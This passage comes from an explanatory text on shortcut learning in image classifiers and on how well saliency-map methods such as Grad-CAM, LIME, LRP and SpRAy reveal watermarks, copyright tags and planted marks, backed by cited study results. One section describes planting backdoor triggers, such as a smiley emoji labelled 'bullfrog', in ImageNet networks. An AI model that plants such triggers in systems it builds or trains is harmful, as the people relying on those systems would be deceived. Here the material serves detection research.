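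They prove that some relationship of this kind always remains. Let Y be the label, B the background and G the source, real or synthetic. If each of two classes favours a different background in the real data, then P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y) however many synthetic images somebody adds. This is because new images don't alter the real ones, and among those the background still predicts the bird. The theorem shows that the clue exists but doesn't show that a network will learn it. A network can use the clue only if it can distinguish real images from synthetic ones.

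Qraitem and colleagues suggest training the network first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the real ones. Each stage uses only one source, so telling the two sources apart doesn't help the network classify the images. They tested this on several datasets with images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The table shows results on real photographs of birds and dogs where at least 95% of each training class had its usual background. The "worst group" is the combination of animal and background with the lowest accuracy.

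| Training data | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images fill the gaps | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| A balanced generated set added to the real one | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| A balanced generated set first, then the real one | 72.6% | 83.4% |

The order of the stages mattered. Training on the real images first and the generated ones second gave 59.6% for the worst group.

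The mixed-data networks' behaviour on generated images fits the explanation that they had relied on whether an image was real or generated. The higher scores alone don't prove this, since pretraining might help for other reasons. The network whose generated images only filled gaps had seen few generated animals in their usual surroundings. On a test set of generated images, its accuracy averaged 82.5% across the groups but was 68.7% for the worst group. The networks trained on mixed data also put real and generated images in separate clusters in plots of their internal representations.

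Even the simplest ways of adding generated images greatly improved results for the worst group in the bird and dog data, whereas the mixture failed badly in the security-label experiment. The difference is that an image's source alone could give away its security label, but not its class in the bird and dog data, where every class contained real images. One weakness of the two-stage method is that the network can relearn the background in the second stage. Qraitem and colleagues gained about 3 more points for the worst group, averaged over their datasets, by combining it with methods that give rare groups more weight.

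### File format and image size

A network that detects AI-generated images is supposed to use the generator's fingerprint, the same trace that ruined the security-label classifier. The artefacts for this detector are differences in how people collected and stored the files.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that in many datasets for detecting generated images, the real and generated images differ in JPEG compression and size. Detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated images, learned from these differences. Removing them made the detectors much less sensitive to compression and substantially changed how well they recognised images from generators they hadn't trained on. Earlier comparisons between generators may therefore partly have measured differences in compression and size.

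If all the real photographs in a dataset are JPEGs and all the generated images are in a lossless format, a detector can learn to classify any picture with JPEG's rounding and 8-by-8 blocks as real. It will score very well on files from the same dataset. But it may mistake a generated image for a photograph after a website compresses it, and it may classify an uncompressed photograph as fake.

An image's original size can leave a clue even when the network only accepts images of one size. If the generated images are all 512 pixels wide and the photographs vary in width, software resizes the two classes by different amounts. The resized images have the same dimensions but different resampling traces.

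*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) checked for the compression problem by reporting results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. In the uncompressed datasets, neither class had JPEG traces. The paper reports that the difference did not affect its own method, which models real images instead of learning from both classes, but that some leading detectors behaved less consistently.

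A more thorough approach is to match the compression of the two classes. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) describes a test set of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images from GenImage, for which the researchers compressed the generated images at a quality close to that of the real ones. Compressing both classes would have left a difference, because the photographs would have gone through JPEG twice and the generated images once.

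Even with equal compression, a detector can tell the two classes apart by subject if, for example, most of the photographs show animals and most of the generated images show people. The researchers therefore also used test sets in which a generator had worked from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that both classes had similar content. For training, they generated variants of real images, including some with a new background.

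Each generated image then has a real counterpart with much the same content, so the detector has fewer differences to learn besides those the generator introduced. The researchers also tested on real and generated pictures from Reddit, Facebook and X, where the files had gone through processing they did not control.

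## How saliency maps point to an artefact

A saliency map can help find an artefact by highlighting the pixels that mattered to a prediction, as it did with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. Looking through the training files works poorly because nobody knows where the artefact is or what it looks like. But the methods for computing these maps define importance differently, so an artefact that stands out in one map can be missing from another.

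### A corner pixel and an object

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "target" as

S = 5c + 0.2(o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + o₄),

where c is the brightness of a corner pixel and o₁ to o₄ are the brightnesses of four pixels on the object. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and all five pixels are white. The score is 5.8, with 5 coming from the corner and 0.8 from the object. A real network has many more inputs and isn't a simple weighted sum, but here we know what a good map should show.

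### Gradients

The simplest kind of saliency map shows the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score S changes as pixel i changes. The gradient is 5 for the corner and 0.2 for each of the object's pixels, so the corner is 25 times as bright on the map as any object pixel.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this to deep networks. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to a particular image I₀ it behaves approximately like one:

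S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and used the largest of each pixel's three colour gradients, so 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3 for red, green and blue become 0.4.

A gradient measures how much the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, not how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the corner's term rises with its brightness c until c reaches 0.5, then stays at 5. Slightly changing a white corner then has no effect, so its gradient is 0, even though the corner still supplies most of the score.

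Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient, xᵢ·∂S/∂xᵢ, measures the pixel's contribution to the score. In the original example, the product is 5 for the corner and 0.2 for each object pixel, and the products add up to the score of 5.8. For any weighted sum, they add up to the score minus the constant b. The method still fails when the corner's term has stopped rising, because the corner's gradient is then 0 and so is the product.

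### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion measures how much the classifier's score falls when part of the image is covered. Covering the corner with black reduces the score from 5.8 to 0.8, while covering the whole object reduces it only to 5. Because occlusion doesn't use gradients, it works even when the corner's term has stopped rising.

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class. Plotting probabilities instead of scores can change the result considerably. If the example's classifier converts its score to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−S)), covering the corner lowers the probability from 99.7% to 69.0%, while covering the object lowers it only to 99.3%. The object then looks almost irrelevant, although it supplies about 14% of the score.

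Occlusion is slow because each position of the patch needs another run of the classifier. A patch 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-by-224 image needs 625 runs, and covering every pixel separately needs 50,176. Occlusion can also miss duplicate clues. If an image has a mark in two corners and either one is enough to add 5 to the score, covering only one doesn't change the score.

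LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides several parts at once:

1. Software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy.
4. It looks for a weight for each patch so that adding up the weights of the visible patches approximately reproduces the classifier's outputs.

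In the last step, the software minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the classifier's output for copy z, and g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the patches visible in it. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes copies count for more when their distance D from the original image is small, and σ sets how quickly this effect fades. The user also limits how many patches can have a weight, which keeps the explanation short.

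In the example, suppose one patch covers the corner, another covers the object, and hiding a patch turns it black. The score is 5.8 with both visible, 5 with only the corner, 0.8 with only the object and 0 with neither. Weights of 5 for the corner and 0.8 for the object fit all four scores exactly. LIME also handles the duplicate marks better. The score is 5 unless both marks are hidden, so each mark gets a weight of 2.5 if the fit includes a constant and counts the four combinations equally.

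LIME assigns importance only to whole patches of an image. A lone white pixel may fall in the same patch as the wall around it, and the map would then highlight that piece of wall. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the sepia tone is in every patch. Traces left by phones and image generators pose a similar problem.

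### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM uses the grids of values that a convolutional layer's filters produce, rather than the pixels. Each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects.

Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value at row i and column j of filter k's grid, which has Z positions. The method averages the gradients over the grid to get one weight for the filter, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

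αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one filter gives 1 in the corner cell when the mark is present, and a second gives 1 in the cell containing the object. Both give 0 everywhere else. If the score is 5 times the sum of the first filter's grid plus 0.8 times the sum of the second's, then α is 5 for the first filter and 0.8 for the second. The map has a 5 in the corner cell and a 0.8 in the object's cell.

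A Grad-CAM map can't be finer than the grid of the network's last convolutional layer. In the VGG and AlexNet networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that grid was 14 by 14. Many networks end with a 7 by 7 grid, so in an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Software usually enlarges the grid smoothly, so an artefact in the corner appears as a soft blob. The blob would look much the same for one white pixel, a copyright tag or a dark smudge, so somebody still has to enlarge that corner of several training images and compare them to identify the artefact.

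Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged grid by a finer map based on pixel gradients. The result has more detail than the grid and, unlike the finer map alone, differs clearly depending on which class it explains. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the finer map looked nearly the same whether it explained the score for "cat" or for "dog", while Grad-CAM highlighted only the relevant animal.

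### Sharing out the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ)·Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is unit j's relevance, the share of the score it has received. The term zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j, usually unit i's value times the weight of the connection. Each unit passes on all the relevance it receives, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

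Suppose the example's classifier has two hidden units, one equal to the corner pixel and the other equal to the sum of the object's four pixels. Their values are 1 and 4, respectively, and they contribute 5 and 0.8 to the score, so their relevances are 5 and 0.8. The corner pixel receives the whole 5, and each of the object's pixels receives a quarter of the 0.8, or 0.2.

In this simple case LRP gives the same result as gradient times input. The two can differ in a deep network, partly because LRP has several versions. If a unit with relevance 5 receives contributions of +6 and −1, the basic rule passes back 6 and −1, but a version that counts only positive contributions passes back 5 and 0. Different versions of LRP can therefore produce different maps of the same network.

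### A black mark

Now suppose the mark is a black pixel, so that the score is

S = 5(1 − c) + 0.2(o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + o₄).

When c = 0 and the object is white, the score is again 5.8, and 5 of that still depends on the corner. The table compares the saliency each method assigns to each mark and to the object.

| Method | White mark | Object, four pixels together | Black mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, ignoring signs | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
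| Gradient times input | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Occlusion with black | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LIME, hiding patches with black | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, if a filter detects the mark | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| LRP, basic rule | 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| LRP, with the first layer's shares based on weights alone | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |

Gradient times input gives the black mark a contribution of −5 × 0 = 0, and covering the mark with black doesn't change the image, so both methods miss it. The gradient-times-input contributions now add up to 0.8 instead of 5.8. A large gap between the total and the score is a sign that something is missing from the map. Grad-CAM still works because a filter that detects a black corner has a value of 1 there, even though the pixel is 0.

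Lapuschkin and colleagues made saliency maps for networks that play Atari video games, where much of the screen is black. Their usual rule would have given the black background no relevance, so for the lowest layer they used a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixels' values.

Covering the corner with mid-grey instead of black would lower the score by 2.5 for either mark, but it would miss a mid-grey mark. Covering the same place with several colours is a simple precaution. The way the images are prepared can also change which marks gradient times input misses. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, which makes black negative and average brightness zero. Gradient times input would then detect a black mark but miss one of average brightness.

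It's better to start with saliency maps of images from the class that has the mark. In the example of the 2,000 photographs, the classifier can recognise the "no target" class by the lack of a white pixel, but if the corner of such a photograph is black, several of these methods would assign no importance to that corner.

### Huskies, wolves and 27 students

A map is only useful if the person looking at it recognises the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They chose 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

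They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME maps.

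| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, since 13 more students mentioned the snow after seeing them. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without maps, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. Both mistakes were also clues to the answer, and nearly half the students had already thought of the background.

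Snow is also easy to recognise and obviously not part of a wolf. A highlighted patch of ordinary-looking wall with one odd pixel in it would be harder to interpret, so the result may not hold for small artefacts.

### The copyright tag on the horses

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find an artefact that nobody had planted. They studied PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Researchers had used the collection for years to compare classifiers.

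A Fisher vector classifier and a deep neural network had almost the same average precision on horses, 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. The Fisher vector classifier is an older method that summarises the edges and textures in many small patches of an image and classifies the image from that summary. The network was pretrained on ImageNet.

In some horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest at the lower left, over a small copyright tag, while the network's map highlighted the horse and rider. When the researchers checked the collection, they found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The tagged photographs came from the same website.

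The researchers then edited some pictures to test the explanation. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the saliency map because they show that the tag changed the classifier's output.

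The comparison doesn't show that neural networks ignore such tags. The network had already trained on a much larger collection, which included related classes such as zebras, and its later training used the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one. The Fisher vector classifier also summarised several areas of the image separately, including each quarter, so it could easily give weight to a tag at the lower left. In the planted-mark experiments, networks that had trained on ImageNet still learned to rely on a single pixel.

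### Clustering many maps

Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, and a classifier's reliance on an artefact is easy to miss when it affects only some images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few examples from each.

The software makes an LRP map for every image in a class. It shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid by adding up the relevance within each cell, then links each map to the maps most similar to it. A table, W, has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, D, lists how many links each map has. The software then calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, which depend on how the links are arranged. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L to compare classes of different sizes.

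The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. If four maps form two linked pairs with no link between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each pair. A weak link between the pairs would raise one zero slightly. In real data, a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump therefore suggest that the classifier uses several distinct clues.

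The analysis found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. The maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted the hurdles at riding competitions. The maps in the other two groups highlighted copyright tags, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

Clustering also exposed an artefact in the network that the researchers had missed when inspecting its maps by eye. The network needed square images, so their software shrank each photograph to 256 pixels along its longer side and filled the gaps by repeating the edge pixels. A 4:3 photograph becomes 256 by 192 pixels, which leaves a total of 64 rows to fill above and below it. If the photograph shows a plane in a clear sky, these rows are plain blue. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted exactly these borders.

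To confirm this, the researchers filled the gaps in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried. Filling the gaps with sky blue raised the score in photographs without aeroplanes. The artefact was not in the original photographs, so nobody could have found it by looking through them.

The researchers also tried a simpler measure, dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the labelled object's box by the average inside it. For example, 0.001 outside and 0.004 inside would give 0.25. The ratio for aeroplanes was low because the network relied mainly on the planes and used the borders as an extra clue, so this measure did not reveal the problem.

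SpRAy works best when a clue affects only part of a class. If all 1,000 target photographs have the white pixel in the same place, their maps may form one large group, with no unusual smaller group to stand out. But an artefact that common should appear in almost any individual map, if the map is detailed enough.

### Tabulating maps by image segment

SpRAy divided the horse tags into two groups because it compares maps by position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) argues that a watermark whose position varies between images would probably end up in several groups. The paper's method, segment attribution tables, instead groups pixels by what they show.

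A separate model first divides each image into named segments such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each segment, the software calculates

average saliency = (sum of the saliency values in the segment) / (number of pixels in the segment).

The method ranks the segments of each image by the absolute value of their average saliency per pixel, then combines the results for many images. Dividing by the number of pixels helps small marks stand out. If a watermark of 100 pixels and a horse's body of 10,000 pixels each have a total saliency of 1, their averages are 0.01 and 0.0001.

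Hinns and Martens tested the tables on photographs of horses and zebras. They trained several networks, each with a watermark in a random corner of a different proportion of the zebra training images. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of these images had it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, even on test images without watermarks, until more than 25% of the zebra training images had it. Beyond that point, the difference in accuracy between the marked and unmarked test sets grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points.

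The tables revealed the shortcut before ordinary accuracy tests did, but those tests did not include horses with a zebra's watermark. Testing on such mismatched images might have exposed the shortcut just as early, as it did with Palepu and Beam's stamped X-rays.

The test also made the watermark easier to find than it would be in practice, because Hinns and Martens built the tables from a fully watermarked test set and had the segmentation model look for watermarks. When a mark is rare, its score also depends on how the software averages saliency across images. The software can average a segment only over the images that contain it, or over all images, counting it as zero where it is absent. If a watermark appears in 20% of the images and has an average saliency of 0.0135 in those, its average over all images is 0.0027.

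The method also depends on the segmentation model finding and naming the relevant part of the image. It suits visible objects such as tags and watermarks, but a single white pixel is unlikely to get its own segment.

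## How reliably saliency maps find an artefact

Lapuschkin and colleagues had to edit photographs to check what they had inferred from their maps. When researchers plant the artefact themselves, they can count how often the maps are right. In some of these tests the maps were almost always right, but in others most of them did little better than an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the classifier.

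### A white square on every car

One of the clearest successes is a classroom example in Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Birchfield trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from cars, using 300 CIFAR-10 images of each, and a second network on the same images with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every car.

The first network's accuracy was 86.5% on clean test images and 83.5% on marked ones. The second scored 98.0% on marked images but 63.0% on clean ones, so it had learned to rely on the square. Birchfield then made gradient and Grad-CAM maps and counted how often a map's brightest point fell within the square's 25 pixels, which make up 2.4% of the image.

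| Network | Test images | Gradient map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The top row shows the network that had not learned to use the square. Its maps never peaked on the square, even though the square is bright and has sharp edges. Both kinds of map therefore reflected what the second network had learned, and not only how the square looked.

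The peaks on clean images can be correct, even though the highlighted corner contains nothing unusual. The second network's rule depends on that corner whether or not the square is there. An empty corner is evidence for "cat", and painting it white would probably change the answer to "car". A gradient measures this kind of sensitivity.

Birchfield does not report how often the first network's maps peaked in the empty corner of clean images, which would show how often a map peaks there by accident. The rate is probably low, since that network's maps never peaked there even when the corner was white.

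Somebody with only clean photographs could therefore find the artefact's position without learning what the artefact is. They would see a highlighted patch of ordinary sky or grass, and might dismiss it as noise or decide that the network recognises cats by the grass. To discover the square, they would have to look at the same corner in the training images.

The example has only one network of each kind, and its mark was about as easy to find as a mark can be, because it was solid and appeared in the same place on every car. According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book from online course notes, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

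### A watermark that stood out in every network

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, got a much worse result with a less obvious link between mark and class. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, each 128 pixels square, and a pale, translucent watermark made up of a logo and some text. They prepared three versions of the dataset:

- In the linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
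- In the balanced version, half of each class had it, so it did not predict the class.
- In the clean version, no photograph had it.

For each version, the researchers trained networks with three convolutional layers on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. Networks trained on the linked version had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same link, but 0.79 on balanced test images and 0.86 on clean ones. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three sets of test images.

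The first group had therefore learned the shortcut, but it also used the animals. The watermark alone would give an AUC of 0.80 on linked images.

The researchers then made saliency maps for every network, using the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They chose five methods:

- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between black and the photograph, then multiplies it by the pixel's value.
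- Gradient SHAP is a close relative that samples such images at random.
- Deconvolution sends the score backwards through the network and keeps only the positive signals at each layer.
- LRP appears in two versions: ε, which is close to the basic rule, and αβ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions.

If the maps mainly reflect what a network has learned about the classes, the watermark should stand out only for networks trained on the linked version. If they mainly reflect novelty, it should stand out only for networks trained without it. If they mainly reflect how visually prominent the watermark is, it should stand out for all three.

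To compare these explanations, Clark and colleagues calculated

relative importance = (average importance of a watermark pixel) / (average importance of any pixel in the image),

ignoring the signs. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a value of 2 means that it received 24% of the total importance. The table gives the averages for watermarked photographs of cats. The last two rows come from the photograph alone, so they are the same for every network.

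| Method | Linked version | Balanced version | Clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel brightness | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The saliency maps highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks, most strongly for those trained without it. When the researchers removed the watermark from the same photographs, the five methods gave the area where it had been a relative importance between 0.99 and 1.24. The results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in a different place in each photograph.

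The presence of the watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method, but whether the network came from the linked or the balanced version explained only 2% or 3%.

That second figure slightly understates how well the maps did, because half of the images in the calculation had no watermark, and the two groups of networks barely differed on those. On watermarked images alone, the figure is about 11% for integrated gradients and 19% for the αβ version of LRP, based on the published averages and standard errors. The maps contained some information about the shortcut, but the two groups overlapped too much for a single map to show which group a network belonged to.

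The highlights may have been accurate, because the watermark did affect the output of networks trained on clean photographs. Their AUC fell from 0.90 on clean test images to 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark. A network can also use a watermark without relying on it as a sign of the class. Suppose a patch of fur has a brightness of 0.5 and the watermark adds 0.2. A network that can estimate the 0.2 from nearby pixels can subtract it and recover the fur's true brightness.

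Clark and colleagues call this suppression and consider it harmless. Most saliency methods measure effects on the score, so they would highlight the watermark here too. Suppression can't be the main explanation for the results, because networks trained on clean photographs had no watermark to learn to subtract. But it is another reason a highlighted mark may not be a shortcut.

### Edge detectors and reversed brightness

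The edge detector in the table is the Laplacian filter from the 1962 report on aerial photographs, and it does not use the network. Its relative importance of 1.79 falls within the range for networks trained with the watermark. A person who sees the watermark highlighted in a saliency map might therefore be looking at something close to an edge map of the photograph.

To separate the effect of edges from the effect of brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel coding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same on a screen, and networks trained on the reversed numbers were about as accurate as before. The magnitude of the edge detector's output also stayed the same.

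Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for networks trained on the linked and balanced versions of the data. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

If the coding is reversed so that white is 0, a pale watermark has values near 0. Methods that multiply by the pixel's value then understate the watermark's importance, just as they missed the black pixel in the earlier example.

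This may explain much of the disagreement with Birchfield's example. Plain gradient maps do not multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, and Grad-CAM uses the outputs of a layer's filters. Clark and colleagues tested neither method. They also averaged importance over the watermark, whereas Birchfield looked for the peak. A watermark can have twice the average importance even when the brightest point on the map is the dog's nose.

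Prominence alone can't explain the copyright tag on the horses either, although Clark and colleagues suggest that researchers should re-examine such successes because a tag is prominent as well as informative. The tag was bright only in the Fisher vector classifier's map, even though the neural network had the same photographs. The difference had to come from the classifiers or from how LRP handles them, and the edits pointed to the classifiers.

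Another possible objection is that Clark and colleagues used the default settings of standard software, although they mention other work that tunes these settings to improve the maps. They reply that tuning usually needs images in which somebody has already outlined the right answer, which a team looking for an unknown fault does not have. Their decision to ignore signs is a more serious limitation, because in a network that had learned the shortcut, the watermark should consistently push the score towards "dog", and a signed map might have shown this.

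### Planted triggers

Edge detectors also did surprisingly well in an earlier test that used backdoors. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted small pictures as triggers in networks trained on ImageNet. For example, they pasted a smiley emoji into a few training images and labelled them "bullfrog". Adding the emoji to other images then made the network classify them as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

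Each trigger was 64 pixels wide and appeared at varying positions in images 224 pixels wide. The researchers softened its edges so that the network would not simply learn to detect a sharp boundary.

They then applied 16 saliency methods to 100 images with triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They scored each map by its correlation with an ideal map that was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and tested an edge detector the same way.

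Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Most of the remaining methods struggled to match it, even though the researchers made the task easier by supplying images that contained the trigger, since a saliency map can't highlight a trigger that isn't in the image.

The scoring was strict because it compared each map with the full square of the trigger. Suppose the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, and a map highlights exactly those pixels, which cover a quarter of the trigger. The map would be correct, but its correlation with the full square would be only 0.48. A person would still find the smiley immediately. So the benchmark is better evidence that the maps are imprecise than that they are useless.

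Casper and colleagues also warn against relying on occlusion for everything, because it can miss very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. Their triggers covered about 8% of the image, a size far better suited to occlusion with a moving patch than a single pixel or a trace across the whole image.

### Dust, tint, lenses and sensors

Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, tested marks that resemble camera faults. They simulated dust that obscures a few pixels, a slight change of hue, a lens effect around the border, and a faint colour pattern from a faulty sensor. They varied each fault by image class, then trained DenseNet-121 networks, pretrained on other photographs, on several image collections.

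On chest X-rays in three categories, every fault reduced accuracy on clean test images from 93.7% to between 33% and 36%, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 88.1% with dust and 84.2% with the lens effect, compared with 87.2% for the original training images. The hue change reduced it to 47.5% and the sensor pattern to 40.4%.

Müller and colleagues gave the same images to a network trained on clean data and a network trained with a fault, and measured how much their saliency maps differed. They also compared two networks trained on clean data, because random differences in training alter the maps too. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. The methods use different scales, so the numbers in the table can be compared only within a row.

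| Method | Two clean networks | Dust | Hue | Lens | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 7.5 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Gradient | 9.7 | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 24.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.0 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The sensor pattern clearly changed the maps from three of the four methods, and dust changed the Grad-CAM maps. The hue and lens faults made almost no difference to the maps beyond the random variation between clean networks. The hue fault is the most worrying, because it reduced accuracy by at least 33 percentage points on all four image collections.

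According to the paper's abstract, even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect with these methods, but according to its conclusion, the methods can indicate them. The results suggest that the methods can indicate the sensor pattern but that the hue change is difficult to detect with them.

A saliency map can therefore sometimes reveal a mark that covers the whole image. The sensor fault has a fine, repeating structure, and SmoothGrad maps of the affected network had a similar checkerboard pattern. A change of hue has no such structure for a map to highlight. Even for the sensor fault, a large difference between two maps only helps someone who has a clean network for comparison and can interpret the checkerboard.

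Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with brightness. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles in a set of 30,000 photographs. Networks trained on these had an AUC of 0.97 on similar test images but 0.64 on test images where darkening and lightening were equally common in both classes. The researchers stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation, then measured how much importance the maps gave to lightness.

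Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in lightened photographs and less in darkened ones, even for networks trained on unaltered photographs. Deconvolution did better because its maps gave lightness extra importance only for networks that had learned the shortcut, and did so in both lightened and darkened photographs.

### When attention to the background is normal

People often assume that a classifier may have a problem if a saliency map marks areas outside the target as important. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. Some datasets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a sign warning of children in a town. Others used random surroundings.

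The researchers made maps with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP and measured how much of the positive importance in each map fell on the sign. Kernel SHAP hides groups of pixels and estimates their contributions, much as LIME does. For one modern network and signs photographed from the front, the Kernel SHAP share was 65.9% after training with random surroundings and 63.3% with the usual ones. The difference was in the expected direction for most of the networks, but it was small.

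Changing the task had a larger effect. When the same type of network trained only on triangular signs, 65.7% of the importance fell on the sign, compared with 58.3% for a network that had to recognise signs of all shapes. Sielemann and colleagues think the second network used the area around a sign because it helps to reveal the outline. That is a sensible way to recognise a triangle, but a saliency map would show it as importance on the background.

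All of these networks were more than 99% accurate, even when the surroundings no longer matched the signs. The study therefore doesn't test how well the maps would reveal a shortcut that seriously reduces accuracy. It shows that no fixed level of background importance separates a sound classifier from a faulty one. Networks trained with the usual surroundings were also slightly more accurate when the test images had them, so using the background can help if signs and surroundings stay linked in real use.

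### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

In most of these tests, the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether such explanations help people who have no particular shortcut in mind. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They made some networks faulty by training them on images in which one class had a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

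To confirm that a network had the fault, they took images it had not assigned to the marked class, added the mark, and counted how many it now assigned to that class. They called a network faulty if the share was above 85% and normal if it was below 10% for every mark and class. They then made three comparisons between maps:

- **Known mark:** how closely the faulty network's map of a marked image matches an ideal map that highlights only the mark.
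- **Unknown mark:** how similar the faulty and normal networks' maps are when the images have no mark.
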